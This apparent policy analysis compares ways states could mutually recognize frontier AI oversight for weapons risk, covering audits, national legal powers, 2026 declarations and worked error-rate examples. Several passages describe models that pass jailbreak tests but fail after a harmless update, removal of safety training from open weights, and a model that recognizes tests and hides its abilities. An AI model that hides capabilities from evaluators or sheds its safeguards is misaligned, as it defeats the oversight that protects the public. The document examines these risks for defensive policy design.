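International bodies that audit national oversight rely on individual states to act on their findings. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines if it decides the country's oversight doesn't meet the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). China accepts foreign crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards. In shipping, the International Maritime Organization audits states, and other countries may detain or turn away ships from a state that fails. An audit can also lead to help. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts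 from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained people there, and the country resolved its significant safety concern.

Despite the common audit, the FAA also runs its own assessments of foreign authorities. States also act alone in a crisis. In 2015, Britain stopped flights to and from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el Sheikh after an airliner that had taken off from there crashed. Under the International Electrotechnical Commission's product certification schemes, which are stricter, certifying bodies review one another and participating jurisdictions may not repeat the tests. States would be unlikely to accept that rule for weapons risk, because a second test may reveal something the first one missed.

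An audit of national AI oversight could assess law and practice separately, as ICAO's audits do. On law, auditors would check whether an authority can demand an unreleased model, stop its release and punish a developer that refuses. On practice, they could watch the authority's testers at work, read past evaluations and trace several warnings from discovery to repair. An authority would do badly on practice if it found a way around a model's safeguards and told the developer but never checked the repair.

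### Political grades, weak developers and secrets

States might put pressure on the IAIO over its grades. Trager and colleagues point out that the permanent members of the UN Security Council largely agree about nuclear proliferation and aviation, but have somewhat divergent interests in AI. A government might also use audits to learn what a rival's companies can do. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology. They also consider making the IAIO an independent non-profit outside the UN.

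Reserving seats for the United States and China would give them a reason to join, but also influence over the body that grades them. Published criteria and written reasons for each grade would do more to protect the grades from that influence, as they did when the FDA assessed European inspectorates.

A country could also get a good grade even if one of its developers is careless. The FAA's programme assesses whether a country can oversee its airlines, but not each airline. The FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX shows that a country with an excellent safety record can still approve a dangerous product. Such a failure matters more for weapons risk than for aviation, because one model with weak safeguards could help an attacker even if every other model in the country were safe.

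The proposal only partly addresses this. The IAIO could monitor companies directly, but only if their home state asked. Leading states could also inspect foreign companies themselves and make access to trade conditional on those inspections. Trager and colleagues accept that such inspections would be controversial and could make IAIO certificates less valuable. Auditors could take the simpler precaution of examining the home authority's work on a sample of developers, including small ones.

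The main safeguard for secrets is that each home authority inspects its own companies, so the IAIO's staff would not need to enter the leading laboratories. Some secrets could still leak through the standards. For instance, the IAIO might need to know how efficient the best training methods have become in order to set a sensible computing threshold. Trager and colleagues recommend the precautions that the IAEA takes with material from intelligence services, such as confidentiality agreements, access for only a few staff and private briefings for the director. A state could also recommend a standard without explaining why, though other states might then be less willing to adopt it. Trager and colleagues do not expect these measures to solve the problem completely.

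They are mostly concerned with industrial secrets, but tests for weapons risk involve another kind. An auditor cannot tell whether an institute tests well for biological risk without seeing some of its questions and results, which may be too dangerous or too highly classified to share. A small group of allied states might manage this better than a global body. Trager and colleagues call this a club approach, and expect its members to share more and to trust one another's judgement when they cannot share. But states outside the club would have less reason to respect its standards.

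### American powers over frontier models

President Trump signed the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June. It directed agencies to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model is covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order states that nothing in this part authorizes mandatory licensing or approval before release.

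The definition of a covered model does not include weapons uplift, so a model that was excellent at biology but poor at hacking could fall outside the framework. The American institute, CAISI, partly fills this gap with separate voluntary agreements to test models before release. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), these agreements focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

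Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed its temporary export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls applied to every foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from the rest, so it withdrew the models from everyone, according to the think tank CEPA. On 26 June, two weeks after the controls began, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

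*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive think tank Center for American Progress, argues that developers can hardly treat a request as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. This describes the incentives persuasively, but a relying authority needs to know when the government would act and under what law. Rozenshtein considers the legal authority plausible. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog casts doubt on it, on the grounds that access to a model may not count as a "release" of controlled technology.

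Rozenshtein suggests that an individual answer could count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. But according to the essay, the Commerce Department's letter named whole models and did not identify any such item. The theory might work better for a model that gave detailed help with a weapon, but a court could still reject it. A foreign state that relied on this power could lose the protection if Anthropic or another developer sued and won.

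The voluntary framework was reportedly ready in early August, but the administration had not published it by mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it barred developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the think tank's article, so the two assessments are not independent.

### European and British powers

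The EU has much clearer legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, mainly through its AI Office. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information from a developer. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. Article 93 lets it request that a developer reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

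These powers apply to developers anywhere in the world that offer their models in the EU. The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. The AI Office does not approve models before release, so it may identify a danger only afterward. A recall also has little effect on weights that people have already downloaded. A model that an American company used only in its own laboratories would probably fall outside the Act.

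Britain's AI Security Institute, part of a government department, is strong at testing but has almost no legal power. Developers give it models voluntarily, and it cannot compel them to hand over a model, correct a fault or delay a release. When American developers withheld their new models in September 2026 at the White House's request, the British government had to negotiate to get access back.

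| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to compel testing | None under the June order | The AI Office can demand information and request access, with fines for refusal | None |
| Power to stop a release | Export controls, on a disputed legal basis; no formal licensing | No approval before release; the AI Office can seek restriction, withdrawal or recall | The institute has none |
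| Developers covered | Those that take part; "covered" status depends on cyber capability | Those offering general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for systemic risk | Those that agree to testing |
| Internal models | Voluntary access during development; California requires some reports on risks from internal use | Mostly outside the Act unless the developer also puts the model on the market | Voluntary access |
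| Updates | The June order has no specific duty | Under the EU code, the developer reassesses a deliberate change that undermines its earlier conclusion | No duty to tell the institute |
| Technical capacity | CAISI, with classified expertise from other agencies | The AI Office, with outside evaluators | More than 100 technical staff at the institute |

### Whether the three systems could count as equivalent

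None of the three licenses the development of frontier models, so none would meet the example standards in the IAIO proposal. The White House order expressly avoids creating a licensing requirement. But those standards are only one option, and a test of whether national systems are equivalent on weapons risk could be less demanding.

The FDA's criteria for European inspectorates, which included legal power as well as staff and resources, are a fairer comparison. Britain would do well on staff and resources but fail on legal power. The EU would pass on legal power, but the AI Office has had its enforcement powers for only four months, so assessors would have little enforcement experience to examine. The United States has skilled testers and has shown that it can take a model off the market, but has not published the rules for doing so.

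The EU could hardly judge the American or British system equivalent to its own today, because it would be replacing duties it can enforce with tests that a developer may decline. Britain and the United States would have more reason to trust the EU's legal powers, but would want to see how well the AI Office investigates weapons risk before giving up their own tests. Britain and the United States have a much stronger case for accepting each other's test results than for accepting each other's whole system, because their institutes know each other's methods but neither country has a law that guarantees its testers access to the next model.

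Any wider finding of equivalence would require different reforms from each jurisdiction. Britain would have to give its institute the right to demand models. The United States would have to publish its framework and include weapons uplift in its definition of a covered model. The EU has most of the powers it needs but would have to show that it uses them well. All three would also need a rule for internal models, since a developer's staff could misuse a model, or a thief could steal it, before it reaches customers.

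### What Article 39 allows

Article 39 of the AI Act would not allow the EU to recognize a partner system's findings on frontier models, even if the EU decided that the system was equivalent. The European Commission's *Article 39*, an online edition that includes amendments up to July 2026, places the provision in the chapter on high-risk AI systems, which are products for sensitive uses such as facial recognition. The rules for general-purpose models are in a different chapter.

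Under Article 39 of the EU AI Act, the EU may authorize a conformity assessment body in another country to check certain high-risk systems against the Act's requirements, if it has an agreement with that country. The body must meet the requirements of Article 31, which cover matters such as independence and competence, or "ensure an equivalent level of compliance". A foreign body may therefore be organized somewhat differently from a European one, but it still checks products against EU rules.

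General-purpose models do not go through this kind of check. The developer assesses its own model and the AI Office supervises the developer, so there is no European certifier for a foreign body to replace. If the EU authorized an American or British institute under Article 39, the institute could check some facial-recognition systems, but its work would not replace a developer's assessment of a frontier model's weapons risk. The AI Office can still use a foreign institute's report as evidence. To make such a report binding, the EU would need a separate agreement or a change in the law.

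### The September call for control of frontier AI

Two international statements from autumn 2026 cover some of what certification would need. The first is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September. It asks companies to adopt safety procedures that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation with sufficient access. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

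That institution resembles the IAIO in setting standards, but the call does not mention weapons, certifying states, trade penalties or accepting another country's test results. It leaves open whether the institution would verify the work of governments, companies or both. It directs its demand for "mandatory" testing at companies and does not commit governments to pass laws requiring it.

The Finnish list has representatives of the European Commission and 20 states, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The text was open to further endorsements, and by the next day Stanciuc counted 21 countries. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said that week he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, a group of major economies.

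### The Paris Declaration

France, Britain and Japan signed the Paris Declaration of 9 November. The first of its three groups of commitments contains a common evaluation framework and a promise to publish findings in a standard format. The signatories also recognize that the international network of AI institutes can help make methods and results "more comparable and accessible" across regions, and agree to set up a shared public repository, which could hold test protocols and results.

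Comparable results would make recognition easier, but the promise to publish covers only non-sensitive findings, and the most informative weapons results are usually sensitive.

The second group of commitments comes closer to recognition. The signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", with oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation. A government could therefore adopt a standard written abroad instead of drafting its own. It would still decide whether a model met that standard, and the declaration does not oblige it to accept another government's decision.

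Developers promise to support independent evaluation where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing arrangements, but this gives Britain no right to demand a model. They also promise mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including models in training or internal use. They acknowledge the danger that people will remove safeguards from open-weight models.

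The third group, on warnings, commits governments and developers to sharing information and building early-warning systems for serious incidents. This would help a relying authority learn that an earlier finding was out of date. However, the text names cyber and loss-of-control incidents, while weapons misuse falls under a general phrase about other signs of serious harm.

The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands), ten companies and four research or civil-society groups. The later list from Government.nl adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. The wording also varies slightly. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes verification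 among the areas that need urgent results, but the Canadian version does not.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris discussions, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. The French safety group CeSIA said that the declaration lacked teeth, and the text sets no shared limits on risk.

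## The three objects compared on updates, self-assessment and depth of scrutiny

No national oversight system for AI is ready to be recognized as a whole, but states could still accept parts of one another's work. Which parts it makes sense to accept depends on what the relying authority still knows after an update, how much of the evidence comes from the developer, and how thorough the scrutiny was.

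| | Model finding | Developer process | National oversight system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model updates | Covers one version; new weights, tools or safeguards can fall outside it | Covers later updates, if the company classifies and tests them properly | Covers every update that the home authority's rules cover, often without the relying authority's knowledge |
| Self-assessment | Varies, but a report can state who ran each test | High: the company runs most tests and auditors check samples | Varies by company, and the relying authority rarely sees how much |
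| Depth of scrutiny | Deepest on one release; a stronger partner can see what is missing and add tests | Deep on records and decisions, shallow on any one model | Deep on the authority every few years, shallow on any one model |

### What survives an update

Applying an old finding to an updated model relies on an argument by analogy that the versions should be equally safe because they are alike. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that such analogies weaken as systems diverge. Common Criteria avoids this problem by certifying one version at a time.

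Testers cannot always tell from outside how much an update will change a model. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves this for safety tests that only put questions to a model. The proof uses two successive layers of a network, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix. If the first matrix is multiplied by some matrix A and the second by the inverse of A, the two changes cancel out and the model gives the same answers as before. But training adjusts each layer separately, so the next training step affects the altered model differently. With a suitable A, one step on harmless data is enough to make the model give a forbidden answer, and questioning the model beforehand cannot reveal that this will happen.

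The team also trained language models that passed standard jailbreak tests but answered harmful requests after one harmless update. A finding about safeguards that is based only on questioning a model therefore does not guarantee that they will hold after its weights change. The team designed these models to fail, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary updates have this effect.

A process certificate stays valid longer because procedures change more slowly than models. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) rates audits of models as the quickest to go out of date and audits of governance as the slowest. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. The same paper explains why a long-lasting certificate can still mislead. Equifax, an American credit agency, had documented its risks and incident procedures but left known software flaws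 unrepaired, and attackers exploited them in 2017.

AISI Japan is working on the same difficulty. Its *活動報告書 概要版* (2026), a summary of its work on certification, warns that traditional assessments may not keep up with products that keep changing. The final step in the institute's roadmap is international mutual recognition, but it doubts that certifying a company's management system is enough by itself.

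Recognition of a national system automatically covers updates, even untested ones, because it applies to whatever the home authority decides. If the home authority lets developers judge which updates matter, as the EU code largely does, the relying authority accepts the developers' judgement too.

None of the three objects covers what third parties do with published model weights. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a few hundred training examples and a few hundred dollars of computing can remove a model's safety training.

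### Where the developer's own judgement enters

Even if a model finding lists who ran each test, the developer may influence which model gets tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes "portfolio blindness", in which auditors establish that a company's best-known product is well controlled but miss a riskier internal model or a version built for one customer. The finding about the product is correct but gives a false impression of the company.

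Process recognition depends on self-assessment by design. It uses what Lee and colleagues call a guideline-based argument: the developer follows a framework, no system that follows the framework poses an unacceptable risk, so this system is acceptable. Auditors can check the first premise, but the second is much harder to establish, and the FDA never tested its own version of the second premise. Outsiders also may not be able to repeat the developer's tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one developer promised to publish key evaluation materials but did not require third parties to replicate the results.

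A state that recognizes a foreign system may still depend on company claims, because most national rules on checking AI provide for self-assessment. CEPA observes that governments do not want to depend on those claims or on classified American assessments. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions on checking AI, of which 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party, with some overlap. Tests of human uplift appear only twice, in the EU code and in the British institute's account of its methods.

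Outside evaluators who work inside a company can reduce this dependence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that they work continuously and have the same access as the developer's own staff in similar roles. The minimum scope it proposes covers the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls on them, and model alignment, but not weapons uplift.

### When one state looks harder than the other

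A detailed finding lets the stronger partner see which tests were shallow. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance that could be used to label each finding. An audit at the lowest level usually takes a few weeks and can miss capabilities that require skilled elicitation. The next level takes months and can show whether a company reported only its favourable results. With these labels, an institute with strong biologists could accept a partner's routine results and repeat the shallow biological tests itself.

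A process certificate gives the stronger partner less information to examine than a model finding does. It may show that the company completed its biological tests on time, but not whether the questions were hard enough. A favourable judgement about a whole national oversight system can hide even more, because it averages over an authority's strengths and weaknesses, such as having excellent chemists but no virologist.

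Few national oversight systems have much depth of scrutiny for other countries to recognize. World Internet Conference experts reviewed public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 40% had reasonably stable arrangements for red-teaming and safety audits. Fewer than 30% had them for mutual recognition, dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement, which the experts assessed as a single measure.

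### A workload example

The figures in this example are invented. Three developers each release two major models and ten updates a year, so testing everything takes 3 × (2 + 10) = 36 assessments. If only one update in five needs retesting, the total falls to 12 assessments, six for major models and six for updates.

| Arrangement | Yearly work | Releases tested under it | Releases not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
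| Findings on every release | 36 assessments | 36 | 0 |
| Findings on major models and important updates | 12 assessments | 12 | 24 |
| Process certification | 3 audits and 6 sampled retests | 6 | 30 |
| System recognition | A third of a system review and 4 spot checks | 4 | 32 |

With model findings, the home authority does the 12 assessments and the relying authority does none. Under system recognition, the table includes only the relying authority's work. The home authority may test many of the other 32 releases, but the relying authority does not see the evidence.

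The 12 findings leave out 24 updates judged minor. If the developer makes that judgement, nobody checks the cases where it is wrong. Three process audits would show how each company handled its releases, but not what the 30 untested ones can do. A system review every three years would also miss changes in the authority itself. If its only specialist in nerve agents resigned a month after the review, the partner might not find out for almost three years.

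Random retests are better at finding a fault shared by many releases than at finding a single dangerous release. Suppose a retest always detects danger. If one release in 36 is dangerous, six retests have a 17% chance of including it, and four spot checks have an 11% chance. If a faulty procedure has weakened a third of the releases, the chance of including at least one rises to 93% with six retests and 82% with four.

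The units of work are not equal either. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates, with very high uncertainty, that an audit at its lowest level costs $300,000 to $600,000 and one at the next level costs $1 million or more. At those prices, 12 basic assessments would cost $3.6 million to $7.2 million, while three deeper process audits and six basic retests would cost at least $4.8 million to $6.6 million. Retests of small updates should be cheaper than full assessments, but with only three developers, process certification may save little money.

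Certifying a developer's process could save time because it would let minor updates go ahead without waiting for the authority. A developer that makes ten updates a year releases one about every five weeks, and a basic assessment can take that long.

### What a second tester adds

Recognition saves work by omitting a second assessment. Suppose two testers each miss 10% of dangerous models, and a warning from either is enough to stop a release. If their errors are independent, they will both miss 1% of dangerous models (0.10 × 0.10).

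Backup systems often fail together. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), a nuclear engineering paper, distinguishes the cause of a failure from the coupling factor that spreads it to several components. If two AI institutes used the same question set and it omitted an important technique, the omission would be the cause and their shared use of the set would be the coupling factor.

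Now suppose that half of each tester's misses have a shared cause. Out of 1,000 dangerous models:

1. Each tester misses 100. A shared cause makes both miss the same 50.
2. Of the remaining 950, each tester misses another 50 for its own reasons, a rate of 50 ÷ 950 = 5.26%.
3. By chance, both miss 950 × 0.0526 × 0.0526 = 2.6 of those models.
4. Together they miss 50 + 2.6 = 52.6 models, or about 5.3%.

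Under pure recognition, the relying authority runs no test, so the share of missed models stays at 10%. Giving up the second test raises that share tenfold if the testers are independent, but less than twofold if half their misses have a shared cause.

| Share of each tester's misses with a shared cause | Dangerous models that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
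| 100% | 10.0% |

Reliability engineers call this share the beta factor. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) gives 1% to 10% as typical for well-designed backup equipment, with higher values where components share a design, environment or maintenance. It uses 50% as a stressed case.

Nobody has published a beta factor for national AI institutes. The nearest evidence is on AI models that grade other models' answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that ten such graders gave about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, because their errors had an average correlation of 0.21. If two testers each missed 10% of cases and their errors had that correlation, they would both miss the same case about 2.9% of the time. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine graders were worth only about 2.2 independent votes.

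Better graders may not solve this, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that a grader tends to overrate weaker models, especially those from its own provider. Human experts may err differently, but two institutes that used the same grading model would share its errors. They would gain more from a second test if they used different graders, questions and specialists.

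Some shared causes of error are harder to remove. A model that recognizes a test and hides its abilities could deceive two careful teams. Repeated testing also produces more false alarms. If each tester wrongly flagged 5% of safe models, two independent testers would together flag almost 10%.

The result changes again if one state tests better than the other. Suppose one state misses 10% of dangerous models and its partner misses 30%. The stronger state's miss rate would triple if it stopped testing and relied on its partner, while the weaker state's would fall by two-thirds if it relied on the stronger one. A mutual duty to accept findings would therefore help the weaker state and harm the stronger one, so the duty might have to apply only to the weaker state, at least in domains where the gap is large.

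### One error across many models

A mistake about one model can stay confined to that model, but a mistake about an authority affects everything it approves. Suppose an authority examines ten dangerous models. If it has an independent 10% chance of missing each one, it will miss one on average and almost never miss all ten. If there is instead a 10% chance that its whole method cannot detect this kind of danger, it will still miss one on average, but it will have a 10% chance of missing all ten.

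This can also happen with separate findings, because the same faulty method could affect all of them. But a relying authority that reads 12 reports a year has 12 chances to notice the fault. Under system recognition, it has four spot checks and might not examine the method again for three years, during which the three developers in the example would make 108 releases.

Each additional dangerous model probably adds a good deal of risk, because it gives more people access and makes it less likely that one company's safeguards will stop an attacker. If a single dangerous model were enough for a catastrophe and further ones added little risk, rare but widespread failures could be safer than frequent isolated ones, because the chance of missing at least one model is 10% with the shared blind spot and 65% in the example with separate errors.

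### Combined designs

States could avoid some of these weaknesses by accepting findings only from national oversight systems they have recognized. The relying authority would first check that its partner has skilled testers, legal access to models and protection from political pressure. It would then accept individual findings, within limits for each weapons domain, and still receive the report for each model. Common Criteria members similarly check one another's certifiers before accepting their certificates.

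Such checks can happen before a formal review. Britain and Canada plan to explore staff exchanges under their Cabinet Office partnership. A Canadian tester who had spent six months at the British institute could judge its elicitation better than an official who had read its manuals.

Process certification suits minor updates best. In the example, the home authority would still test the six major models and the six important updates, and certified companies could release the other 24 after running a fixed set of weapons tests. The agreement should list changes that never count as minor and let the authority reclassify an update.

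A certificate could lapse automatically when its conditions change, which *Frontier AI Auditing* calls live certification. Incident reports could trigger the lapse. According to The Straits Times, President Trump's AI task force said in October 2026 that developers must report security incidents with their models. Employees could also raise warnings through the confidential whistleblower channels that governments promised in the Paris Declaration, published by Government.nl. Neither commitment yet provides for suspending a certificate, so a recognition agreement would have to do so.

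The relying authority could also keep a right to test models itself. In an example where the home authority misses 10% of dangerous models, and half of each authority's misses have a cause common to both, the benefit depends on which assessments are repeated. If the relying authority repeated three of the 12 assessments at random, and danger was spread evenly among the 12, the share missed would fall only to 8.8%. If four in five of the dangerous releases were major models, and it repeated all six assessments of major models, the share would fall to 6.2%. Random repeats are still useful for detecting a weak method, and the home authority may work more carefully if it knows a partner might repeat the test. But the right is worth little without guaranteed access to the model before release.

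### Assumptions that would reverse the ranking

On these invented figures, a relying state that most wants to avoid missing a dangerous model would prefer to recognize model findings, then process certifications, then national oversight systems. If it cared most about limiting its workload, it would prefer the reverse order. The preference for findings depends on several assumptions.

With 30 developers instead of three, recognizing findings would require 120 assessments a year and certifying processes would require 30 audits, while the relying authority could still review the national system once every three years. If authorities lacked the staff for so many assessments, a good system review with more spot checks could be safer than a long queue of hurried findings. Faster updates would favour process certification. If each of the original three developers made 50 updates a year, the authority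 would have 36 assessments even if only one in five updates needed retesting, but it would still have only three companies to audit.

The ranking also assumes that someone can identify which updates matter. If dangerous changes were as common among the 24 supposedly minor updates as among the 12 tested releases, model findings would not cover two-thirds of them, even if testers made no mistakes. Regular process audits with random retests might then work better. Strong evidence that companies with good procedures rarely release dangerous models would also favor recognizing developer processes, but nobody has yet produced it.

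One testing team could miss fewer dangerous models than two. If recognition let states pool their specialists and this cut the miss rate from 10% to 4%, the pooled team would miss fewer than two separate teams with a joint miss rate of 5.3%. It would miss more if the separate teams' errors were nearly independent, because together they would then miss only about 1%.

Secrecy could remove the advantage of findings. A finding is better than a general judgement about the home authority only if the relying authority can examine the methods and results. If everything except the conclusion is classified, the relying state would have to trust the authority that made the finding, and would need to assess that authority first.
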